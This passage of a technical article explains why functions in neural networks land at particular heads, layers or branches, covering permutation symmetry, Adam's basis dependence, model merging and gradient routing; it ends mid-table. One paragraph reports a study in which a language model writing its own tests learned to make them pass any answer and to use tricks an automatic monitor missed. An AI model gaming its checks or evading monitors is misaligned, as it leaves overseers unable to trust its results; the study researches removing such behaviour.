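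For a layer of any size, let W be the weights into the layer, b the constants it adds, and V the weights of the next layer. A permutation matrix P puts the neurons in a new order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give the rule for keeping the function the same:

W becomes PW, b becomes Pb, V becomes VPᵀ

If a permutation matrix P reorders the neurons in a layer, applying Pᵀ to the next layer's weights undoes the reordering, and the network's output stays the same. This works because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it. A small network with three layers of 512 neurons therefore has about 10^3498 equivalent versions.

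Attention heads have the same symmetry, because a layer adds up their outputs and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Swapping two heads doesn't change the layer's output if their query, key, value and output matrices move together. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have about 479 million possible orders, and reordering the heads within each of its 12 layers gives about 10^104 combinations.

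### From interchangeable heads to equal chances

Because of the symmetry, a circuit could use head 2 or head 7 equally well. Whether training produces the two versions equally often also depends on how the starting weights are distributed and on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

1. Before training, the software draws the weights of every head in a layer from the same random distribution. Any particular set of starting weights is therefore exactly as likely as the same set with heads 2 and 7 exchanged.
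2. Imagine one run from each of these starting points, with the same data in the same order. Both networks produce the same outputs. Each weight in head 2 of the first network therefore has the same gradient (the rate at which the model's error changes with that weight) as the corresponding weight in head 7 of the second.
3. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest common optimizer, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Neither calculation involves the head's number, so after every step the second network is still the first with two heads exchanged. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, prove this for both optimizers.
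4. Every possible trained network is therefore exactly as likely as any renumbered version of it.
5. If exactly one of the H heads in a layer ends up with some role, each head has a chance of 1/H of being the one.

If two independent runs of a model with 12 heads per layer each form a single induction head in layer 5, the chance that the two heads have the same number is 1 in 12.

The argument assumes that all heads in the layer have the same connections, distribution of starting weights and learning rate. Some architectures have parts that differ in these ways and so are not interchangeable. Random choices during training, such as which units to switch off, must also not favor any head number. The definition of the role must not depend on the order of the heads, because a researcher who scans them in order and reports the first one above some threshold will report low numbers more often.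 Rounding errors depend slightly on the order in which a computer adds values, but there is no obvious reason for them to favor head 5.

The 1-in-12 figure also requires the two runs to have independent starting weights. Runs that share starting weights may agree far more often. Each head is equally likely to take on the role only before the software draws the weights. After that, the heads differ, and those differences may largely decide which head takes on the role.

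Nothing in the argument applies across layers, because heads in different layers read different information.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two runs will often agree on some head numbers by luck. Suppose a function uses 4 of the 16 heads in a layer in each of two independent runs. Each of the first run's heads has a 4 in 16 chance of also being one of the second run's, so the runs share 4 × 4/16 = 1 head on average. There are 1,820 ways to choose 4 heads out of 16, which gives the full distribution:

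| Heads in common | Ways to choose the second run's heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | 27.2% |
| 1 | 880 | 48.4% |
| 2 | 396 | 21.8% |
| 3 | 48 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05% |

The two runs would therefore have at least one head number in common 73 percent of the time even if head numbers meant nothing. They would have three or more in common less than 3 percent of the time. But across twelve such layers, the chance that at least one layer has three or more in common is about 28 percent.

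The percentage of shared heads can be even more misleading. If a function uses 12 of the 16 heads in each run, the second run can use at most 4 heads that the first did not. The runs must therefore share at least 8 of the 12, or two thirds, regardless of training.

Comparing more runs also makes a chance match more likely. With ten runs and one relevant head out of 12, the probability that at least two runs have that head at the same number is more than 99 percent.

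A simple baseline comes from shuffling the head numbers within each layer of one run many times and counting how often the shuffled numbering matches the other run at least as well as the original does. If the original matches clearly better than the shuffled versions, one of the assumptions above has probably failed, for instance because the runs shared starting weights. Researchers can also ignore head numbers, as Bali and colleagues did, and compare each head with its best match in the same layer of another run. This needs a baseline too, because the best of 16 candidates will look fairly similar even if none of them corresponds to the original head.

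### Rotations inside heads and in the residual stream

A head's query and key affect the model only through their dot product, q · k. If q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), the dot product is 3 + 2 = 5. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), whose dot product is also 2 + 3 = 5. Any other angle works too, as long as the query and key matrices rotate together. The first number in a head's query therefore has no fixed meaning, even when we know which head it belongs to. The value and output matrices can rotate together in the same way.

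These rotations give a model a lot of freedom. In the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, each of the 144 heads has queries and keys of 64 numbers. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) counts 580,608 independent ways to rotate inside the heads, equal to about 0.5 percent of the number of parameters. The paper also shows how to remove this freedom by adding unlearned vectors to the queries and values. These vectors provide a fixed direction, so a rotation relative to it makes a difference.

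The exact symmetry depends on how the model represents the order of the text. In the original transformer, stretching a head's queries also leaves its output unchanged if its keys shrink to compensate. Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which turns each pair of numbers in a query or key by an angle that depends on the position in the text. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that the queries and keys of these models have much less freedom, because each pair can only rotate and change scale by itself, apart from unusual special cases. Each pair turns at its own speed, so the pairs within a head are not interchangeable and their numbering is not arbitrary, although the numbering of the heads still is.

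The residual stream can rotate too. If its orientation were arbitrary, a piece of information would normally be spread over all the numbers in the stream. In a stream of 1,280 numbers, the magnitude of each would be about 1/√1280, or roughly 3 percent, of the length of the vector representing that information.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports a different pattern in a real model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates sometimes took extreme values. Rotating the recorded activity at random spread the information over many coordinates and removed the extreme values, so something had aligned the information with the axes.

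Elhage and colleagues ruled out two likely causes of the extreme values. The first was layer normalization, which rescales the stream and depends slightly on the axes. They replaced it with a version that doesn't, and the extreme values remained. The second was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which they ruled out because rotating the trained model hardly affected its performance. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The extreme values vanished from the stream but persisted in the coordinates in which the layers compute. They provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, which adjusts each weight separately in those coordinates.

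### Why Adam's steps depend on the coordinate axes

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. It then changes the weight by:

−(learning rate) × m / √(v + a tiny constant)

On the first step, after the usual correction for starting both averages at zero, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value. Every weight with a clearly nonzero gradient therefore moves by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size.

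Renumbering the weights doesn't affect how Adam trains them, although rotating the axes does. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (5, 0), so Adam moves only the first weight. If we exchange the weights, the gradient becomes (0, 5) and Adam moves only the second, which is the original step with the weights exchanged. If we instead rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (3, 4), Adam moves both weights by the same amount, in the direction (−1, −1). In the new axes, the original step would point in the direction (−3, −4). SGD does step in that direction, because it follows the gradient.

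The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes the same contrast for whole models. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it and then undo the rotation, SGD produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, while Adam produces a different one.

Singh (2026) tested this inside attention heads in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. He trained pairs of two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The networks in each pair started with exactly the same function, but he had rotated every head's query and key matrices in one of them. He trained both on the same data in the same order. As a control, he trained other pairs that differed only by a tiny random change to the weights.

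With SGD, the rotated pairs stayed as close together as the controls. With Adam, they separated at the first step, about ten thousand times as far as the controls did. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices, which rotation doesn't affect, differed by 56 percent. The two networks had therefore learned different attention patterns rather than the same patterns in different coordinates. Singh found the same early split in networks as wide as GPT-2 small. He also showed that Muon, a newer optimizer, follows rotations as SGD does, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't make the axes special.

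This dependence on the axes helps in training language models. When Xie and colleagues rotated GPT-2's parameter space and trained the model with Adam, its error fell much more slowly than with the ordinary axes.

Adam may cause information to line up with single coordinates of the stream, but it doesn't make any particular coordinate special, because it updates them all by the same rule. If the starting weights also have the same distribution for each coordinate, the exchangeability argument applies again, and the largest values may be in coordinate 80 in one run and coordinate 911 in the next.

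### Renumbering one network to fit another

If two runs differ only in how they number their units, the right renumbering should turn one trained network into the other. The exchangeability argument implies only that a network and its renumbered copies are equally likely, so two runs could still learn functions or mechanisms that no renumbering would make equal.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early attempt to match units between networks. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different starting weights, and all four reached between 58.6 and 58.9 percent accuracy. They recorded each unit's responses to the validation images and correlated them with the responses of every unit in the same layer of another network. They then looked for each unit's best partner, both with and without allowing units to share partners.

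| Convolutional layer | Units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Many units in the first layer had nearly perfect counterparts, but in the fourth layer almost none had even a moderately good one. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same content. If one network has six units for human faces and another has five, one of the six will have no partner. In the first two layers, the researchers could predict a unit well from a few units in the other network, on average about five in the first layer and between two and three in the second. In the later layers, their predictions were poor even when they used any number of units. Since they compared only units in the same layer, a feature that formed one layer later in the other network would also have counted as missing.

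Ainsworth and colleagues tested renumbering in a more demanding way, by averaging the weights of two networks. If network B is a renumbered copy of network A, the right renumbering makes their weights identical, and the average is A itself. With the wrong numbering, the average mixes unrelated units and usually performs badly. They measured this with the loss barrier. Loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and λ runs from 0 to 1:

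barrier = highest loss of (1 − λ)A + λB, minus the average loss of A and B

Git Re-Basin compares three ways to choose the renumbering. One pairs units with similar activity, another pairs units with similar weights, and a third adjusts the renumbering until the averaged network performs well. All three removed the barrier between networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Matching the weights also removed it for wide versions of ResNet, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, renumbering lowered the barrier by 67 percent at best.

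The method failed for narrower networks and early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two solutions that no renumbering could connect, so its successes must depend on which solutions training tends to find. Even a barrier of zero doesn't prove that two networks are renumbered copies, because the average of two somewhat different networks can also work well.

Matching two transformers takes more than renumbering their components. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained small six-layer models from different seeds and adjusted one model in each pair before averaging the two. Their language models used a smaller version of the GPT-2 design.

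| Adjustment to the second model | Barrier, image model on CIFAR-10 | Barrier, language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Renumber heads, neurons and stream coordinates | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Renumber heads and neurons, rotate the stream to match the weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| The same, then improve the match by training | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last step hardly changed the order of the heads and neurons. Almost all of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation of the stream, so matching the weights had already found a usable order for the heads.

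Rotations inside the heads matter as well. Tran and colleagues first match the order of the heads and then align the inside of each matched pair. They tested this on models with four heads per layer, where they could try all 24 orders. After they replaced and retrained the first attention layer, their method chose an order that ranked between second and fifth best on average. But the right order alone left between 62 and 91 percent of the original loss barrier on average, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Also aligning the inside of the heads reduced it to about 7 to 11 percent.

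A better match between weights does not always give a useful combined model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, found an exact formula for the best rotation between two heads. When they averaged two image transformers, applying this rotation raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 7.6 to 10.2 percent. The averaged model still did not work, since random guessing among the ten categories would give 10 percent. With the best merging method they tried, the rotation raised accuracy only from 32.1 to 32.5 percent.

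Some differences between networks remain even after alignment. Singh trained rotated pairs on text with Adam, rotated one network in each pair to fit the other as well as possible, and averaged the two. The average still had a loss 0.052 nats higher than the original networks (a nat is a unit of prediction error). With optimizers whose updates rotate along with the weights, averaging caused essentially no increase in loss. Copies that shared a short period of training before they separated could also be averaged without increasing the loss, even with Adam.

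Matching becomes much harder when researchers retrain all the layers of a larger model. Tran and colleagues could usually connect two versions of a model when they replaced only its attention layers. When they replaced every layer, they succeeded only on small datasets. They found no connection on ImageNet or on three large text collections, although they tried many head orders and seeds. They point out that a connection could still exist. Nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer, and no known method guarantees the best match.

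As long as the heads in a layer start out interchangeable, a role that exactly one of them takes on is equally likely to end up at any number. If the runs learned different mechanisms, some heads in one model will have no counterpart in the other under any numbering, but that wouldn't make the head numbers any more informative.

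## What ties a function to a particular layer or branch

Two heads are interchangeable only if they receive the same inputs, send their outputs to the same destinations and have the same built-in properties. A difference in any of these can tie a function to a location. Some differences only rule out a few locations, while others let a designer choose the exact location before training starts.

### Later steps need later layers

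An induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head it relies on, so in a two-layer model the previous-token head must be in the first layer and the induction head in the second. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports a model whose previous-token heads were heads 1 and 4 of the first layer and whose induction heads were heads 6 and 7 of the second. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) examines a model whose previous-token head was head 0 of the first layer and whose induction heads were heads 5 and 6 of the second. The two models had to match in layers, and the one head number they share, 6, is an unsurprising coincidence because each layer has so few heads.

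If the second step of a two-step circuit must be in a later layer than the first, the circuit can occupy L(L − 1)/2 pairs of layers in a model with L layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 66 such pairs, while GPT-3 has 96 layers and 4,560 pairs. In a deep model, then, the order of the steps alone is very little help in predicting where a circuit will be.

An induction head has to come after the head it depends on, which makes some layers more likely than others. If all 66 possible pairs of layers in a twelve-layer model were equally likely, the induction head would be in layer j with probability (j − 1)/66, which is 1.5 percent for layer 2 and 17 percent for layer 12. Two runs would put it in the same layer about 12 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if every layer were equally likely. Training doesn't pick pairs at random, but the calculation gives a baseline. It shows that a function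 can tend to appear late merely because something else has to come before it.

The longer a circuit is, the fewer layers each of its steps can occupy. In an L-layer model, step i of a k-step circuit can be no earlier than layer i and no later than layer L − k + i. In a six-layer model, each step of a four-step circuit has only three possible layers, and the whole circuit has 15 possible arrangements.

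The number of layers a circuit needs also depends on the architecture. In many transformers, the neurons in a layer read the residual stream after that layer's heads have written to it. Pythia models compute a layer's heads and neurons in parallel, as Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) point out in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*. A Pythia neuron that uses a head's output must therefore be in a later layer, so the same circuit may take up more layers than in GPT-2.

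### Why residual connections loosen the order

In a network without residual connections, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so information from layer 3 can reach layer 9 only if every layer in between copies it. A two-step circuit would form most easily in neighboring layers, and a twelve-layer model has only 11 such pairs. A transformer's residual stream keeps earlier outputs available to later layers, so the circuit could use any of the 66 pairs of layers.

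Residual connections also mean that some layers have no required order at all. Suppose one layer adds f to the stream and the next adds g:

output = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

If two residual layers, f and g, don't respond to what the other adds, the output is x + f(x) + g(x) in either order. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) likewise describe the layers of residual networks as branches that work partly in parallel. In very deep image networks such as ResNet-152, they typically saw these layers specialize, and they suggested that a layer's exact depth matters little there.

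The order of a circuit's steps therefore constrains their positions relative to one another much more than it determines which layers they occupy. The whole circuit can move to earlier or later layers as long as its inputs are available there and subsequent layers can still use its result.

### Heads with built-in differences

Some architectures build in differences between the heads of a single layer. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced ALiBi, which represents word order by lowering each attention score by a slope times the distance between the two tokens. Each head has its own slope, fixed before training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. Because attention depends on the exponential of the score, a slope of m multiplies a head's attention to a token d places back by e^(−md), before the head rescales its attention weights to sum to 1.

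| Slope | 10 tokens back | 100 tokens back | 1,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1/16 | 54% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 1/256 | 96% | 68% | 2% |

A head with slope 1/2 could copy a word from 1,000 tokens back only if that word scored about 500 higher than nearby words. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) describes a steep head that can effectively use only the nearest 124 tokens. In a text of 2,048 tokens, that head cannot reach 88.3 percent of the token pairs it could otherwise connect. Information can still travel further through heads in successive layers, though it probably loses detail on the way.

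The clearest sign that functions settle on particular slopes comes from BLOOM, a family of language models that uses ALiBi. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) examined four sizes of BLOOM and found that 31 to 44 percent of heads put most of their attention on the first token. Many transformers without ALiBi also have such heads, but in BLOOM they are concentrated at the same head numbers across layers. Counting from 0, these are heads 9 to 15 in the two models with 16 heads per layer, and roughly heads 20 to 30 in the two with 32. At each of these numbers, 56 to 94 percent of the layers had such a head.

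The formula in Schallon's paper gives these heads gentle slopes, from about 1/32 down to 1/256 in the smaller models, although Schallon attributes the pattern to steep ones. In the larger models, the affected range starts at nearly the same slope, around 1/40. Gentle slopes also explain the pattern better, because a head with a steep slope cannot attend to the first token from far into a text.

A gentle slope seems to make a head much more likely to concentrate on the first token in ordinary training, but it does not guarantee this. Schallon gave new random weights to 108 heads within the affected range of one model and retrained only those heads. All 108 stopped concentrating on the first token, although their slopes had not changed. Each model size was trained only once, so the evidence for consistency is agreement between four models of different sizes.

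Clark and colleagues offer weaker evidence for useful functions. They trained small models with four heads per layer and compared the models' word predictions with the time people take to read each word. ALiBi improved the match, and its mixture of slopes was important to that improvement. The researchers suggest that heads with different slopes may follow different grammatical relations.

Rotary position encoding creates differences inside each head instead, because it rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys at different speeds. In the usual version, a head with 64-number queries and keys has 32 pairs. The fastest turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 0.00013. If a query and key match perfectly at distance zero, moving them one token apart reduces the fastest pair's contribution by 46 percent (1 − cos 1) and the slowest pair's by less than one part in 100 million.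 A previous-token head has to distinguish neighboring positions, which it cannot do with the slowest pairs alone. Heads that look for a particular meaning at any distance probably rely on slow pairs. But every head has the same 32 speeds, so the head numbers remain arbitrary.

### Branches in image networks

Image networks provide stronger evidence that restricted connections organize functions. Some divide their layers into branches, groups of neurons that cannot use one another's output until the branches rejoin. An early example was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described in their 2012 paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network was too big for the memory of one graphics processor (GPU), so they split most layers evenly between two. The first layer had 96 filters, 48 on each GPU. Filters in the second layer took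 input only from the 48 on their own GPU, while filters in the third layer took input from both GPUs.

Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that when they trained a network split across two GPUs, the first-layer filters on one GPU mostly detected black-and-white edges and textures, and those on the other mostly detected color. This happened in every run, whatever the starting weights, but which GPU had which kind of filter could vary.

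The exchangeability argument predicts this exception. Because the two halves have the same design, color should end up on each GPU half the time. The split determines which features are grouped together, but which GPU each group ends up on is arbitrary.

Voss and colleagues report that the same division forms in other architectures if their first few layers are split in two. It also forms when the training images show places instead of the objects in ImageNet.

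They found even sharper specialization in InceptionV1, an image network whose layers have four branches of different sizes. One layer has 256 neurons, of which nine distinguish color from black and white. All nine are in a branch of 32 neurons. In the next layer, all 30 neurons that detect curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes are in a branch of 96 out of 480. If the nine color detectors were distributed at random, the probability that all of them would be in that branch is:

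32/256 × 31/255 × … × 24/248 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

The same calculation for the curve detectors gives about 1.7 × 10⁻²³. Voss and colleagues give looser limits of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰.

These figures assume that the researchers chose the groups of neurons in advance. In fact, they noticed the pattern while browsing the network, so they could have picked whichever groups looked most concentrated. But even with a million groupings to choose from, chance would produce a match as good as the color detectors' at most about 0.25 percent of the time. The clustering is real, but the calculation doesn't show what causes it.

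Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop:

1. By chance, the first part of one branch starts with slightly more useful color information than the other branches.
2. The second part of that branch can improve most quickly by learning features that use color.
3. Training then strengthens color features in the first part, because more of the neurons that read from it now depend on them.
4. The small initial difference grows until most color features are in that branch.

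They present the loop as an intuition and did not track it during training. If they are right, the loop explains why related features cluster in the same branch, but which of several identically designed branches they end up in is still a matter of chance.

InceptionV1's branches differ in design, which complicates the explanation. The specialized branch is the smallest branch in the first of the two layers, and its filters cover 5 × 5 positions in the image rather than 3 × 3 or 1 × 1. Curve detectors might therefore form in a 5 × 5 branch because they need a larger filter. Voss and colleagues argue against this because the 5 × 5 branch specialized in color in one layer and in curves in the other. The two layers are adjacent and contain fairly similar features at the same scale, so if filter size determined the specialization, both 5 × 5 branches should have contained both color and curve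 detectors.

Neighboring 5 × 5 branches can specialize very differently, which is a good argument against filter size as the whole cause. It also makes a given branch's function harder to predict, since the curve detectors might be in a different branch after retraining. Voss and colleagues mention that branches for curves seem to be common in other networks, but they examined only this one carefully.

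Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied five later layers of the same trained network using sparse autoencoders, which separate a layer's combined activity into individual features. In four of the layers, features in the 5 × 5 branch tended to represent animals, such as particular species, body parts or animals facing left or right. In the other layer, they tended to represent complex shapes.

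The specialization was much less complete than in the earlier layers. In one layer, the 5 × 5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 528 neurons, accounted for about 0.4 to 0.6 of the size of a typical animal feature. If "size" means the length of the feature's vector, a feature spread evenly over the layer would score about 0.35 (√(64/528)), so the preference is modest.

### A division that exists without branches

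Since the same division appears in such different networks, Voss and colleagues asked whether branches merely reveal groups of neurons that would form anyway. They took the absolute values of the weights between the first two layers, using unbranched versions of both, and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns of strong connections between neurons.

The most important pattern separated color from black and white. The next seemed to separate fine detail from coarse detail. Both appeared whether the network was trained on ImageNet or on pictures of places.

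This suggested a prediction: a network with more than two branches should divide by level of detail as well as by color. They trained a small network with four branches in its first layer, and the branches specialized as follows:

- fine detail in black and white
- medium detail, mostly in black and white
- medium detail in color
- coarse detail in color

The result supports the idea that the images and the task create the groups, and that the architecture only gives them separate places to form. But it comes from early visual layers, where features are simple and different networks are most alike, so later layers may behave differently.

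In a comment on the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes compared branches with the brain's two main visual pathways, one of which helps identify objects while the other represents where they are. They wrote that many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental instructions to specialize, whereas the artificial branches specialized without such instructions. They concluded that the crucial step in brain development may be the one that separates the pathways.

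Separate pathways alone would not explain why each function is in the same part of the cortex in nearly everyone. AlexNet also had separate pathways, and its color processing could end up on either GPU.

### Penalizing distance between related units

Designers can impose an arrangement on units that would otherwise be interchangeable. In a topographic network, each unit has a fixed position on an imaginary sheet, and training encourages nearby units to respond similarly. A comparable pressure to keep connections short may help organize brains. In 2024, Eshed Margalit and colleagues trained image networks with a penalty that encourages this similarity, and TopoLM applies such a penalty to a language model. Topoformer, another language model, instead restricts connections between distant units.

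A penalty that depends only on distances does not determine where on the sheet a function goes. Rotating a square sheet by a quarter turn or reflecting it preserves all distances, so every map has eight versions with the same penalty. If nothing else distinguishes the positions, a cluster that forms in the top left corner in one run could just as easily form in the bottom right in another. A further asymmetry, such as input that always arrives at one edge, would be needed to fix its position.

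Giving the penalty more weight also leaves the network less freedom to reduce its prediction error.

### Sending chosen data to chosen weights

Gradient routing fixes the location itself. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed it as a way to put a particular ability in a known part of a network. The network processes every example in the usual way, but the designer controls which parts learn from it. Ordinary training works backward from the error and computes the gradient at each unit v from the units u that use its output. Gradient routing adds a factor α:

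gradient at v = sum over all u of α × (gradient at u) × (effect of v on u)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 for certain connections and examples, no gradient from those examples passes back through those connections to update the parameters behind them.

Researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. A second decoder, which received only the last 16 numbers, learned to reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The reconstruction errors hardly varied across 20 runs. Ordinary training would not have favored either half of the 32 numbers for any digit.

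Researchers could even choose a single coordinate of the residual stream to hold a function. While training a 20-layer language model, they let the training signal from predicting the word "California" pass only through coordinate 0 in layers 6 to 18. Afterward, this coordinate was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not applied the restriction to those words. Adding a single number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

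The spread from "California" to "Sacramento" is an example of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the chosen region contains a useful feature, the model also uses that feature for related data. This reduces the error on those data, so there is less pressure to learn the same feature elsewhere. The process resembles the feedback loop that Voss and colleagues proposed for branches, except that the initial advantage comes from the designer's choice rather than from chance.

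In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of absorption. Their version, selective gradient masking, computes all the gradients normally and then sets some of them to zero before the weights change. They reserved part of a network for Spanish and trained it on English and Spanish stories. When they measured the gradients with masking switched off, Spanish text still mainly affected the reserved weights.

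In another test, a fifth of the Spanish text had no label and so could train the whole network. The part of the network not reserved for Spanish learned only about as much Spanish from these 144 million tokens as an ordinary model learns from 965,000.

In a larger test with Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in every layer for biology. After they deleted these parts, the model was worse at biology than models of equal general ability that had never trained on the biology articles. This is possible because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology, and the reserved parts had absorbed some of it. Restoring the model's performance on biology took 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 steps after a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

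Two newer methods add neurons for this purpose instead of reserving existing ones. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to the MLP layers for each of several subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, so that they could switch each subject on or off separately. The method worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

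In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on number puzzles where it also wrote the test that checked its answer. An automatic monitor flagged tests that passed any answer, but it missed other tricks. When they penalized flagged attempts, the model learned a different trick about 26 percent of the time. When they instead routed flagged attempts to added neurons and later deleted those neurons, the cheating almost disappeared, including the kinds the monitor could not detect.

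All of these methods have some cost:

| Method | Reserved location | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues, stories | added neurons in certain layers | worse on other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed |
| Shilov and colleagues, Wikipedia | 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer | 5 to 6 percent more computation for the same general ability |
| Roland and colleagues, stories | one added module per subject in each layer | general ability equal to that of an ordinary model after 94 percent of its training |
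| Ward and colleagues | added neurons in every layer | often worse at the intended task than a model trained with penalties |

Deletion can also damage abilities that the designer wanted to keep. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to the first 80 neurons of each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the error more on ordinary web pages (by 1.94) than on virology texts (by 1.69). After brief retraining, the damage was mostly confined to virology. Ward and colleagues suggest that such losses may occur because some useful abilities form in the reserved neurons if ordinary data also train them.

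Even these methods do not completely fix a function's location. If a designer reserves one head per layer, that head's number is the same in every run. But the 64 reserved neurons in a layer are interchangeable, and the designer does not specify which of the reserved layers will contribute most to the function. Routing also does not guarantee that the ability is absent from the rest of the network. If the features that form in the reserved region do not help with the unlabeled examples, training will not push the model to use them on those examples, and it may learn the same behavior elsewhere.

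## How starting weights choose between equivalent locations

If every head in a layer could take on a role equally well, a small accidental difference between their starting weights often determines which one does, because training enlarges that difference. The random order of the data also affects the outcome, mainly early in training.

### Why identical heads stay identical

If two heads in one layer start with exactly the same weights, they produce the same output. Each weight in one head then has the same gradient as the matching weight in the other, so the heads remain identical after every training step. Random batches of text don't make them differ, because both heads process the same batch. Random starting weights do, because the heads are then different before training begins.

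*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies heads whose random starting weights differ, but not in any useful way. The model is a single attention layer that averages its heads' outputs. Each input is a sequence of vectors, one containing a signal and the rest only noise, and the layer has to return the vector with the signal. In one version of the task, part of the signal is the same in every sequence, while the sign of another part varies randomly between sequences.

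Training had two stages. All the heads first learned to respond to the constant part of the signal, then diverged in how they responded to the flipping part. In a simulation with vectors of 10,000 numbers, the second stage took about ten times as long to begin as the first.

Sagitova and colleagues prove that heads equally aligned with the signal stay equally aligned under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps and no random variation between batches. Only differences in the starting weights or the randomness of real updates can make their alignment differ. Random updates can do this because the heads' weights differ in other ways, so the same batch affects them differently.

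The delay before the second stage follows from how small the starting differences are. A random vector of D numbers typically has an alignment of about 1/√D with any given direction, or 0.01 if D is 10,000. Suppose the difference between two heads grows at a rate g in proportion to its current size:

difference at time t = (1/√D) × e^(gt)

The difference reaches 1 at t = ln(D)/(2g), which fits the finding that the delay grows with the logarithm of D. If the starting difference had the opposite sign, the heads would swap roles. The delay also varied between runs. To reproduce a particular simulation, Sagitova and colleagues had to put its actual starting values into their equations.

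Physicists call this kind of process spontaneous symmetry breaking. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026) describes a related case, in which an attention head is too small to treat all directions in space equally. Every rotated copy of the best head is equally good, but a trained head can be only one of them.

### Three places for one induction circuit

Several pairs of layers may be able to do the same job, even though heads in different layers are not interchangeable. For *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer model with one head per layer, which can form an induction circuit in three ways. The model saw four pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one pair, and had to produce that pair's second token.

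They described the model by the strengths of seven simple actions instead of by all its weights. (The notation below replaces the Greek letters in the paper.)

- p₁ and p₂ are how strongly the heads in layers 1 and 2 attend to the previous token.
- m₁₂, m₁₃ and m₂₃ are how strongly a later layer looks for the current token among the marks left by an earlier one. For example, m₁₃ is for layer 3 using the marks from layer 1.
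- r₂ and r₃ are how strongly the output uses what layers 2 and 3 have retrieved.

The actions that have these strengths belong to a larger set. Musat and colleagues prove that if a model's attention and output weights consist only of actions from this set, the average gradient changes only the strengths of those actions. The proof assumes, among other things, that the tokens are interchangeable. It doesn't show that a model with other starting weights will move toward this simple form, although the researchers saw this happen in their experiments.

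They then ran several thousand training runs. In each, they set m₁₂ and m₂₃ to random values between 0 and 0.6 and all other strengths to zero. After training, they kept one circuit at a time and counted the one with the lowest error as the winner.

| Layers of the circuit | Strengths it uses | Starting values that seemed to favor it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | p₁, m₁₂, r₂ | large m₁₂ and large m₂₃ |
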